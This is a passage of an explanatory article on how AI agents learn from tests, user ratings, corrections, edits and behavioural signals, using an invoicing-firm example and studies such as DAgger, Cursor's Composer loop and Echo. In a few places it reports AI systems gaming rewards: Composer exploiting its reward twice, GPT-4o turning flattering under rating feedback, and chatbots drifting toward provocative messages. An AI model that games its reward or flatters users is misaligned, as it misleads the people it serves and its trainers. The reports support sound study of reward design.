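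Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or type errors. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish one of the four, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average for a whole task. The sample is very small, and METR's own staff made these judgements.

METR ran a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), with four maintainers who normally decide what gets merged into three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR treated this rate as a perfect score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers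 would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the original problem.

The agents had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. The problem for training doesn't depend on the exact rate. A reward based only on tests treats a change that a maintainer would accept and one that a maintainer would reject as equally good. The invoicing firm could add automatic checks for formatting and missing documentation, but it would still need someone to judge whether the code is easy to maintain. A single reviewer's verdict would be a noisy reward too, given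 that METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their projects had once merged. (Whether users keep or edit the work afterwards is a separate signal.)

METR also looked at some changes that had failed the tests and found a valid solution among them for only one of 27 bug reports, which suggests fewer over-strict tests than OpenAI's audit does. METR didn't choose these cases at random, and the two findings may be compatible anyway. Weaker models fail mostly because of their own mistakes, but as a model improves, it solves more of the fair problems, so faulty tests cause a larger share of its remaining failures. If so, the invoicing firm would have to check its tests more carefully as its agent improves.

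### Failed calls that the agent repeats

Even when the tests are sound and the error message is accurate, the agent has to respond to the message sensibly. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that small models often don't. He tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights in a simulated office, where they called tools to manage files, contacts and calendars. When a call fails, an agent's software normally adds the call and its error message to the context and asks the model to continue. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write the same wrong call before and after they were added.

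After a call failed, all six models became more likely to repeat it. The average probability of the failed call, among four possible actions, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they repeated the failed call exactly on an average of 19% of the items, up from 0% before the failure. The smallest model did so on 43% of the items, and two of the six never did.

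Gumaan attributes most of the effect to copying. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, which now includes the failed call. To separate the effect of the call from that of the error message, he replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Neither more detailed error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. When the error message quoted the failed call, as many programming tools do, repetition became slightly more likely.

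Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. The invoicing agent would then see that the function name in its last call didn't exist, without seeing the wrong name again. In a test where one small model worked freely on 24 tasks, deleting the failed attempts raised exact repeats from 31% to 80% of its failed actions, because the model was back in the situation that had led to the mistake and made the same choice. Blocking the exact text of earlier failed calls reduced repeats to 8%.

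However, fewer repeats didn't lead to more completed tasks. The model solved 42% of the tasks with or without the block, since it often had no better approach to try. The instruction not to repeat calls raised this to 58% without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

The larger models in Gumaan's study copied less, but he warns against assuming the trend holds for models far larger than those he tested. Gehring and colleagues saw copying even in models with 8 and 70 billion weights, which returned the same program after an error before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning with real error messages, those models made larger changes between attempts and repaired more of their mistakes.

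## Corrections, ratings and thanks from users

Once the new tax rule passes its tests, the next feedback comes from the accountant who asked for it. If she gives the work two stars out of five, the agent can learn how unhappy she is, but not why. A complaint that the totals are a cent out helps the agent locate the error. A correction, such as "round the tax on each line, not on the total", specifies the fix. She could also work through an invoice by hand while the agent records each step, which would show the whole procedure, including parts she would not think to explain.

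Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much each extra piece of information helps. They took answers to hard questions about code, mathematics and logic, and used Gemini 3 Flash to insert one error into each. The same model and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers, with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often the models repaired the error.

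| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| There is an error | 90% | 60% |
| What the error is | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The verdict alone helped, but the smaller model gained three times as much from the full correction. The larger model found most of the errors without help, so corrections are useful to a strong model for the few mistakes it can't find itself. The feedback in this experiment was always right, because the model that wrote it had also inserted the error, whereas real users can be vague or mistaken.

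### Who responds and who stays silent

Few users rate an answer, probably because rating takes effort and gets them nothing, whereas a correction may get them a better answer. Explicit feedback is uncommon in ordinary messages too. *WildReward* (2026) examines 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. About 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. Most of the neutral messages were simply new requests. (A user who reads the answer and leaves doesn't appear in these figures at all.)

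The share of user messages that contain feedback depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. But the sample was tiny, and they counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. They also found that praise was rare.

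The people who respond are not a representative sample. Suppose 90 of 100 accountants are satisfied with their agent, and 5% of the satisfied ones leave a rating, compared with 30% of the others. On average, only 60% of the ratings will be positive. A trainer who knew both response rates could correct for the difference, but nobody observes the opinions of people who never answer.

Some feedback also rewards the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when they inspected the data, they saw users praising chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused. *WildReward* describes the reverse case, where users complained about a correct refusal. Even sincere ratings can mislead. In 2025, user ratings contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattering people.

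Politeness causes a further problem, because people often thank an assistant for trying even when it hasn't helped. A user who writes "Thank you so much, I'll look on my own" sounds friendly but is leaving without what she needed. Kongsilp, whose small models learned overnight from their day's work, had a much larger model write user reactions and then label them. It labeled half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, even though it had written them.

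### Corrections while the work is under way

A demonstration is the richest of these signals, but it covers only the situations that the expert got into. If a senior developer records how she changes a tax rule, the recording won't show what to do after editing the wrong tax table, because she never edited it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out what this gap can cost. Take a learner that copies an expert over an episode of T steps, and let ε be the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert in a situation from the expert's own episodes. After its first mistake, the learner may be in a situation that no recording covers, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 can therefore spoil T steps, one at step 2 can spoil T − 1, and so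 on. Adding these up gives at most about ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T. The paper states the limit as

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

J is the expected total cost of an episode in which each step costs between 0 and 1, π is the learner and π\* is the expert. With ε = 0.001, the learner's extra cost is at most 0.1 for 10 steps but can reach 10 for 100 steps. These are worst-case figures, but on some tasks the extra cost does grow this way.

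The remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the situations that the learner reaches. The method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts by training the learner on demonstrations. The learner then does the task, and the expert records what she would have done in each situation it got into. The trainer adds these corrections to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats the process, keeping the version that does best in a final check. The limit becomes

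J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε′ + a constant.

Here ε′ is the lowest error rate that a single learner could achieve across all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If u stays small as episodes get longer, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 3 and ε′ = 0.001, the total cost of a 100-step episode exceeds the expert's by at most 0.3 plus the constant.

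This result requires an expert who can give the right action in any situation the learner's mistakes lead to, and a learner that can copy her there. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. Mistakes must also be recoverable. An agent can undo a bad edit in a draft within a step or two, so u is small, but it can't call back a refund that has reached the customer's bank. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u is as large as T and the quadratic growth returns. The proof also assumes a simpler training problem than that of a large neural network, so the result can guide work on language models but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

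Asking an expert to comment on every step takes a lot of her time. It takes less if she watches and takes over only when something goes wrong. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used this approach to train the model described in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of two robot arms. The model started from demonstrations and then practised on real robots, folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator took control to correct a mistake.

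A second model learned from these results to predict how many steps remained until success. The company used the predictions to label each action as better or worse than a set standard. It always labeled the operators' corrections as better, assuming that experts correct well. It then trained the robot on all the actions and their labels. During later work, the robot received the "better" label as an instruction.

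After learning from its own attempts, the final model completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as before, and failed about half as often. For box assembly, it learned in two rounds, each using 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. The robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round than at the start, but about twice as many after the second.

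These gains don't show what the corrections alone contributed, since the robot also learned from its unaided attempts. On an easier laundry task, it became 50% more productive over two rounds without any corrections. Amin and colleagues think corrections are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the work and operators are inconsistent and can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They used corrections mainly to remove large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't have found by itself.

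### Feedback found in ordinary conversations

Most users never sit beside a system to correct it, but some of their ordinary messages contain corrections. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models directly on such messages. Their method uses the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with an answer once it has read the user's reply. For each token of the original answer, they calculated

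log π(token | conversation, reply) − log π(token | conversation),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the token. Training makes a token more likely if this difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one of their examples, a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. The superfluous words then become less likely. When the next message was about something else, the differences were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from it.

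Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models of about four to eight billion weights on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another group had selected because they contained feedback. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard technical questions. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by eight points on a general helpfulness test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard questions. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less and lost 0.6 points on the hard questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

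*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) likewise reports clear improvements from reinforcement learning on users' conversations, especially in serving individual users. Both that study and the WildChat experiments trained on stored conversations, so neither tested a deployed model whose updates change what its users say next.

Liu and colleagues had less encouraging results. They collected answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone. They then fine-tuned older seven-billion-weight models on the new answers. One of these models, Mistral-7B, did better on a test of short questions when trained on WildChat answers that took account of the complaints (6.3, against 5.8 for answers written from the request alone), but much worse on a harder test with longer requests (32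 against 52). Training on answers to randomly chosen requests gave the highest score of the three on the harder test, 56. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder test contains precise requests, which a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the problem is partly how researchers score the answers. In their test on real conversations, access to the user's feedback raised the share of complaints that Gemini 3 Flash resolved from 70% to 89%. But a stronger model, which compared the answers written with and without feedback, could not see the feedback itself. When only the answer written with feedback had resolved the complaint, the stronger model preferred that answer 34% of the time, and otherwise chose the other or called a tie. It tended to reward better style over a corrected fact.

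This reply is convincing for the artificial errors, where the right answer was known and human checkers mostly agreed with the automatic scoring. For the real conversations, the scoring agreed only weakly with the human checkers (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had models revise single answers and didn't train on the results, so their work doesn't refute the losses from training that Liu and colleagues found. However, a language model scored Liu and colleagues' tests too and may have had the same bias.

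Both groups face the question of how widely a correction applies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each piece of negative feedback should affect the answers to everyone who asks the same thing, and only 48% passed. If somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, future users shouldn't all get vegan pasta. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* points out that a single message may also call for several changes that apply in different circumstances. The accountant's rounding rule might apply to one customer, the whole firm or everyone in the country, and her message may not show which.

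*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested several learning signals from chatbot conversations. A chatbot trained to get any reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people respond to provocation. A signal that combined the joyfulness and length of replies reduced the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

Suhr and Artzi (2023), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, repeatedly updated an agent using feedback from its users. People gave the agent instructions and watched it carry them out, giving yes-or-no feedback as it went. Over thousands of interactions, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points, and the feedback was about as useful for training as demonstrations. The conditions were unusually good because users saw the actions they were judging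 and responded immediately.

### Nightly learning from thanks and complaints

Kongsilp tested what happens over weeks when conditions are worse. He ran 127 "lives", each a fresh copy of a small model with its own nightly training. Most lasted 14 days, and some lasted a year. In the first four experiments, the model shopped in a simulated online store for a simulated user. It regularly took an exam on 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

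The first experiment compared five arrangements, with a user who reacted plainly to each purchase.

| Who chose the lessons | What the judge could see | Mean score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own check | The true outcome | 63 |
| A fixed rule | The user's verdict, without misreadings | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
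| Nobody (no training) | Nothing | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly before they declined. By day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. Kongsilp followed five lives with the user's words for a year, and they ended at an average of 5. When lessons depended on the user's plain verdicts, no failure was accepted as a lesson, but verdicts were so rare that no life collected more than seven lessons in two weeks. Three of those lives still reached 54 or more, and the other two hardly improved.

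Kongsilp then built a separate model to interpret the user's reactions. Its input was the request and what the user did and said next, but not the work itself, and it didn't change during a life. A first version did fairly well with the plain user. For the next experiment, he made the simulated users behave more like people by having them answer vaguely, give up politely or leave without saying anything. He also trained a second version of the model on more varied reactions.

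Three of the five lives that used this second version fell to scores between 0 and 3 on the first night and never recovered. Each had learned from one to three conversations in which the user politely gave up and the reader mistook this for success. In one case, the user wanted loafers in a certain size for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this the top mark with 92% confidence, so the model learned from the failed attempt. The other two lives reached 55 and 57.

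The third version of the reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and discards it if not. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. However, it recognised 59% of real acceptances, down from 70%. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had learned from a single give-up on its first night and fell to 0.

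Those four lives then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received about two lessons a day, while the lives trained on true outcomes received about twenty and stayed near 62. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause, but lives in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests testing a model that gets only two lessons a day, all chosen by the true outcome.

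In the last experiment, on customer service, the customers couldn't see the result, and 80% of the accepted lessons were failures they had given thanks for. The larger of the two models went from solving 23% of its exam tasks to 4% in 30 days. Misplaced thanks accounted for only part of the drop, since the same model fell to 13% when it trained only on true successes. About three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks. The model improved on airline tasks but got much worse at telephone support, which it never practised.

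Across 97 of the 14-day shopping lives, the share of failures among a life's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score (−1 would mean every life with a larger share of failures ended lower). Part of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night is a cleaner test because all the lives started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used one of the three readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

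The models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and nearly all they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase. They bought something in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes. A large model that can already finish a task might not collapse after one bad lesson. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shopping user himself. He also built the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and its labelled examples included a nearly identical give-up, so its success with the same user isn't an independent test. The judges weren't compared under quite the same conditions either, because with every judge except the true outcome, the model also got a second try at rejected attempts and was trained on the results.

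Kongsilp advises learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. At the invoicing firm, the system could show the accountant a recalculated refund next to the original sale before asking whether the work is right. Otherwise, her thanks for a correct invoice could train the system to charge the wrong tax on refunds.

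## Accepting, editing and keeping the work

The accountant may never say what she thinks of the new tax rule, but the firm's software can record what she does with it. She may accept the change, rewrite part of it, ask for the same thing again or close the window. The software can also record whether the code is still in the program a month later. These behavioural signals take no extra effort from her, and even users who would never leave a rating produce them. But because she is trying to get her invoices out rather than teach the agent, each action has more than one possible reason.

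| What the user does | What a trainer may conclude | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the work | It was right | It was nearly right, and fixing it was more work than keeping it |
| Rewrites it | It was wrong | It was right, but she prefers other wording or has changed her mind |
| Keeps it for a month | It works | Nobody has looked at that part of the program since |
| Repeats the request | The first attempt failed | She wants the same change for a second customer |
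| Leaves | She gave up, or she was satisfied | Her phone rang |

Companies set rules for measuring such behaviour. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft counts the code suggestions that users accept, dismiss or ignore, and the accepted characters that remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Five minutes is long enough for a programmer to notice a misspelt name, but too short for faulty code to reach a customer and cause a wrong refund. Cursor, the company behind the Tab tool, measures what fraction of an agent's changes remain after fixed intervals, according to Heule and Katz in *Continually improving our agent harness*. It also has a language model read the user's next message. Cursor treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting in an error report as a sign of failure, but a user who moves on may not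 have tested the last feature yet.

Each measure favours some kinds of work over others. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, Copilot's developers originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. They began to count accepted and retained characters as well. That measure favours longer suggestions, which can raise it even if users keep the same proportion of each one.

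How much work users keep also depends on how closely they check it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 59% of the code that the agents wrote ended up in a commit (a saved version of the project), and users deleted most of the rest. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, and 56% where the user and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues caution that the agents may have done better work in the first group or the users may have checked less. Less checking is probably part of the reason, because those sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as the shared ones, though the projects may also have differed. Rewarding agents for code that survives would therefore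 have favored the less secure code.

Approval by a project's maintainers is a stricter test, but it also comes early. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 changes written with Claude Code, and notes that this result does not show whether quality holds up over the following months.

Users can respond differently to suggestions even when the model stays the same. In one of Microsoft's experiments, two randomly chosen groups of users received suggestions from the same model, but for one group the editor stopped bringing back ignored suggestions in a different form. That group dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions (95% confidence interval about 13.5% to 31.3%), while the number of accepted suggestions didn't clearly change. A trainer who compared dismissals before and after such a change could mistake an improvement in the editor for an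 improvement in the model. Microsoft uses these measures to choose between finished models. During training, the reward comes instead from a language model that grades the suggestions.

### Cursor Tab and the decision to suggest nothing

Cursor does train on behaviour, and Tab's hundreds of millions of daily requests supply plenty of it. A user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the objective with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

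0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above that threshold and to show nothing otherwise. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions, but the figures don't show that they received more useful ones.

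Tab is an unusually easy case for learning from user behaviour. Each episode is one short suggestion, and the user reacts within seconds, so credit assignment is almost trivial. Tab still needs on-policy data, because the policy gradient is an average over suggestions sampled from the current model. Once training has changed the model, the old log contains too many suggestions that the model now rarely makes and too few that it now makes often.

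Each request also brings only one suggestion and one reaction, which rules out GRPO's group comparison. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source reconstruction of Tab's loop that therefore gave up this comparison and accepted noisier updates. Its editor plug-in counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still thinking. The project didn't have enough real users to train on, so a language model scored the suggestions instead. A small model's scores rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this doesn't show that the loop works with people.

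### How Cursor retrains Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Composer does much more in an episode than Tab, because it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and that training on real use avoids the errors of a simulated user. One cycle of the loop has six steps:

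1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to its users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
3. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
4. The training program calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and updates them.
5. Cursor tests the new version for regressions, meaning things that it does worse than the old one. One of the test sets is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' real sessions.
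6. If the tests find no significant regression, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor hasn't published the formula for the reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output.

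Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without confidence intervals, starting rates or the number of users. In Microsoft's Copilot experiments, the margins of error for accepted suggestions were at least 5%, so a change of 2% or 3% would have been indistinguishable from chance. Cursor's test may have been much larger, but outsiders cannot check this. Shorter waiting times may also have made users more patient with the same quality of work.

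Effects this small are one reason the loop needs large batches. Suppose users keep 60% of the agent's edits and a better version would raise this by 2.28%, to about 61.4%. Cursor would need about 10,000 edits from each version for the difference to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance variation), even if every edit were independent. Training is harder than this comparison because of credit assignment. The invoicing firm, with perhaps a few dozen changes a month, could never fill such a batch, and Cursor can only by pooling the work of many customers.

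Speed matters because it keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues write that older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, in an old log, users might keep short edits more often than long ones. Every further update from that log would make the model's edits shorter, even if they were already too short. A new log would contain users' reactions to the shorter edits.

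The loop has other drawbacks. Cassano called this kind of training "pretty inefficient", because each update requires a very large step and many processors sit idle while the company waits for reactions. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied much of the computing infrastructure, added that live use doesn't allow the 16 or even 128 attempts at one task that a simulation does. A strange experiment in the live product also spoils somebody's work, rather than just wasting some computing time as it would in simulation. The model must already be good before the loop can start, because people won't use a bad one and so won't produce feedback. Dzhulgakov described the live training as a cherry on top of the simulated training, in which Cursor first teaches Composer to reason and use tools.

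Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Composer currently gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours will get fewer reactions, but each will be to a finished piece of work, which the user can judge more clearly than a single edit. The researchers are adapting the loop to this change. They have already repaired the reward twice after Composer learned to exploit it.

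### The user's edits as training data

A rejected suggestion gives the trainer only a verdict, but if the user then writes her own version, the trainer also has a correction.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) was an early attempt to use such examples. Its method inferred the preferences behind a user's edits and applied them when generating later responses, without changing the weights. It did better than the alternatives on two tasks, but GPT-4 played the user in both. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, turned to training the weights and showed that one edit provides three different learning signals. If the agent wrote y and the user changed it to y′, a trainer can

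- fine-tune the model to write y′,
- train it to prefer y′ to y, or
- treat the size of the change from y to y′ as a cost and use reinforcement learning to reduce it.

Imitating y′ works well if the user fully corrected y. If she fixed only the worst fault, y′ may still be poor, and it is safer to assume only that it is better than y. Learning from the size of the edit doesn't require judging how good y′ is, but size is a crude measure of how serious the fault was. Changing a tax rate from 0.19 to 0.07 is a tiny edit that would correct every affected invoice, while renaming a variable throughout the program is a large edit that corrects nothing. Since no method was best for every kind of user, Misra and colleagues trained several models with different methods and used the edits made in live use to choose which model to rely on. This combination did better than any single method across a range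 of settings, again with simulated users.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried learning from real programmers' edits on a large scale. They used CodeBuddy, a code completion tool that over 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud use each day, with an average of 273 requests per person. When the tool receives a request, it stores the text before and after the cursor as two anchors. The developer may accept its suggestion, change it, or ignore it and type something else. The system waits while she works between the anchors. When she moves to another file or alters an anchor, it takes the text now between them as her final version.

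This text often contains far more than one suggestion should, so a larger language model cuts it down to the next logical unit, such as a line or a function call. A language model then discards samples that contain faulty code, passwords or personal data, and those where its assessment of whether the developer needed any code at that point differs from the log. Some of the remaining samples are empty, to teach the model being trained when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 samples, one empty sample for every ten others worked best, and a larger share made the model suggest code too rarely. The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning of a model with about seven billion weights.

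Over five months, the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The AI-generated share of all code also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model hadn't simply become more selective about when to make a suggestion. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 37.55%, compared with 25.01% for a model trained on static data, so the model probably hadn't only learned the habits of Tencent's staff. But Dong and colleagues were also improving the extraction, the filters and the mix of samples over the same period. Their figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the users' edits and how much from the larger language model's trimming and checking.

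GitHub's experience with short suggestions contradicts the Echo paper's claim that a model can't game acceptance, though Echo reduces this risk by using fewer very short samples. The paper concedes that a developer's final code may be a temporary compromise. If she writes an exception for one customer into a tax rule to get a late invoice out, Echo may teach the model to write such exceptions. The code is also final only in the sense that she has moved on. If she finds a refund mistake a week later and fixes it, the first sample will still contain the mistake.

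### Reactions to work that nobody offered

Most logs contain the user's reaction to what the agent offered, but no version she wrote herself. They also lack the counterfactual, which is how she would have reacted to something else. This gap matters when a trainer wants to use an old log to judge whether a different way of working would do better.

Suppose the invoicing agent can respond to a request in two ways, with a small patch or by rewriting the whole function. Its old version usually rewrote the function for simple requests and usually chose a patch for hard ones, with some random variation. The firm has this log of 2,000 requests:

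| Request | What the agent offered | Times offered | Times kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Rewrite | 900 | 720 (80%) |
| Simple | Patch | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Hard | Rewrite | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Hard | Patch | 900 | 360 (40%) |

Users kept patches more often than rewrites on both easy and hard requests. But the agent used patches mostly for hard requests, so overall users kept only 45% of the patches, compared with 75% of the rewrites. A trainer who rewarded whatever users kept most often overall would teach the agent to rewrite everything.

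Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to actions that the old version rarely took. The estimated average reward of a new version π, based on n requests that an old version μ handled, is

V(π) = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Here sᵢ is the situation in request i, aᵢ is the action the old version took, and rᵢ is the reward, which is 1 if the user kept the work and 0 if not. The propensity, μ(aᵢ | sᵢ), is the old version's probability of taking that action in that situation. If the agent offered a patch for one simple request in ten, each such patch has to represent ten requests, including nine where the agent offered something else.

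For a new version that always offers a patch, π is 1 for patches and 0 for rewrites. The estimate is (90/0.1 + 360/0.9)/2,000, or 65%. For a version that always rewrites the function, it is (720/0.9 + 30/0.1)/2,000, or 55%. The weighting reverses the ranking, so the better option, patching, now comes first. The 65% estimates only how often users would keep the patches, which may differ from how often the patches would be right.

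The price of this correction is a noisier estimate. Take the simple requests alone, and let q be the probability that a user keeps a patch. A logged request then contributes 1/μ with probability μq, and otherwise 0. The average contribution is q, as it should be, but the average of its square is q/μ, so its variance is

q/μ − q².

The variance grows without limit as μ approaches zero. With q = 0.9, it is about 8 if the old version offered a patch 10% of the time and about 89 if it did so 1% of the time. The firm would therefore need about eleven times as many requests at 1% as at 10% to get an equally precise estimate. At 1%, the log would contain about ten patches for simple requests, each with a weight of 100, and one user's decision to keep or delete a patch would move the overall estimate by five percentage points.

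The problem is much worse in long episodes, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps. If a new version is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 logged steps, that episode gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few episodes can then outweigh all the others. Trainers can cap the weights, which reduces noise but biases the estimate. For an agent like Composer, it is easier to collect fresh data every few hours so that the old and new versions stay close together.

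Weighting can't help with an action the old version never took. The method also fails if the agent's choice depended on something the log doesn't contain, like the tax-server outages in the earlier example. To get usable data, the firm would have to let its agent sometimes choose the option that looks worse, and record the probability of each choice. It could reasonably do this with patches and rewrites, but not with tax rates on real invoices.

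Microsoft's Copilot team uses a language model to screen new models. The language model is given a recorded situation, the old suggestion and the user's reaction to it, and predicts whether the new model's suggestion would do better. This method can evaluate any suggestion, including ones no user has seen, but it yields only a prediction, and Microsoft still runs A/B tests with real users before it releases anything.

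## The system's own judgment of its work

The language model that screens new versions of Copilot judges another model's work, but a model can also judge its own. This produces a signal for every attempt, including those that no user reacts to. The invoicing agent could reread its refund code for faults, a method researchers call self-critique. It could score the code against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "handles invoices without a date". It could write two versions and decide which is better. Or it could work out the tax on a difficult invoice twenty times, take the most common answer as correct and reward every attempt that reached it.

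These methods need little besides computing time. But the judgment comes from the same weights as the work, so it may contain the same mistakes.

### When checking is easier than producing

Suppose a customer pays €12,480.35 without saying which of its 40 unpaid invoices the payment covers. Forty invoices allow about a trillion combinations, so finding one that matches may take a long search, but checking a proposed combination only requires adding up its invoices. A model that rarely finds a match can still recognise one, and training can use that judgment to make the model find matches more often. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) lists other tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify). For example, a mathematician may need years to find a proof that the program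 Lean can verify in seconds.

This advantage disappears when the model doesn't know the fact that would expose the error. If the invoicing agent believes that every refund uses today's tax rate, it will write the rule that way and approve it on review. The agent could catch a mistyped rate by rereading its work, because it knows the right one, but it can't learn the law on refunds that way.

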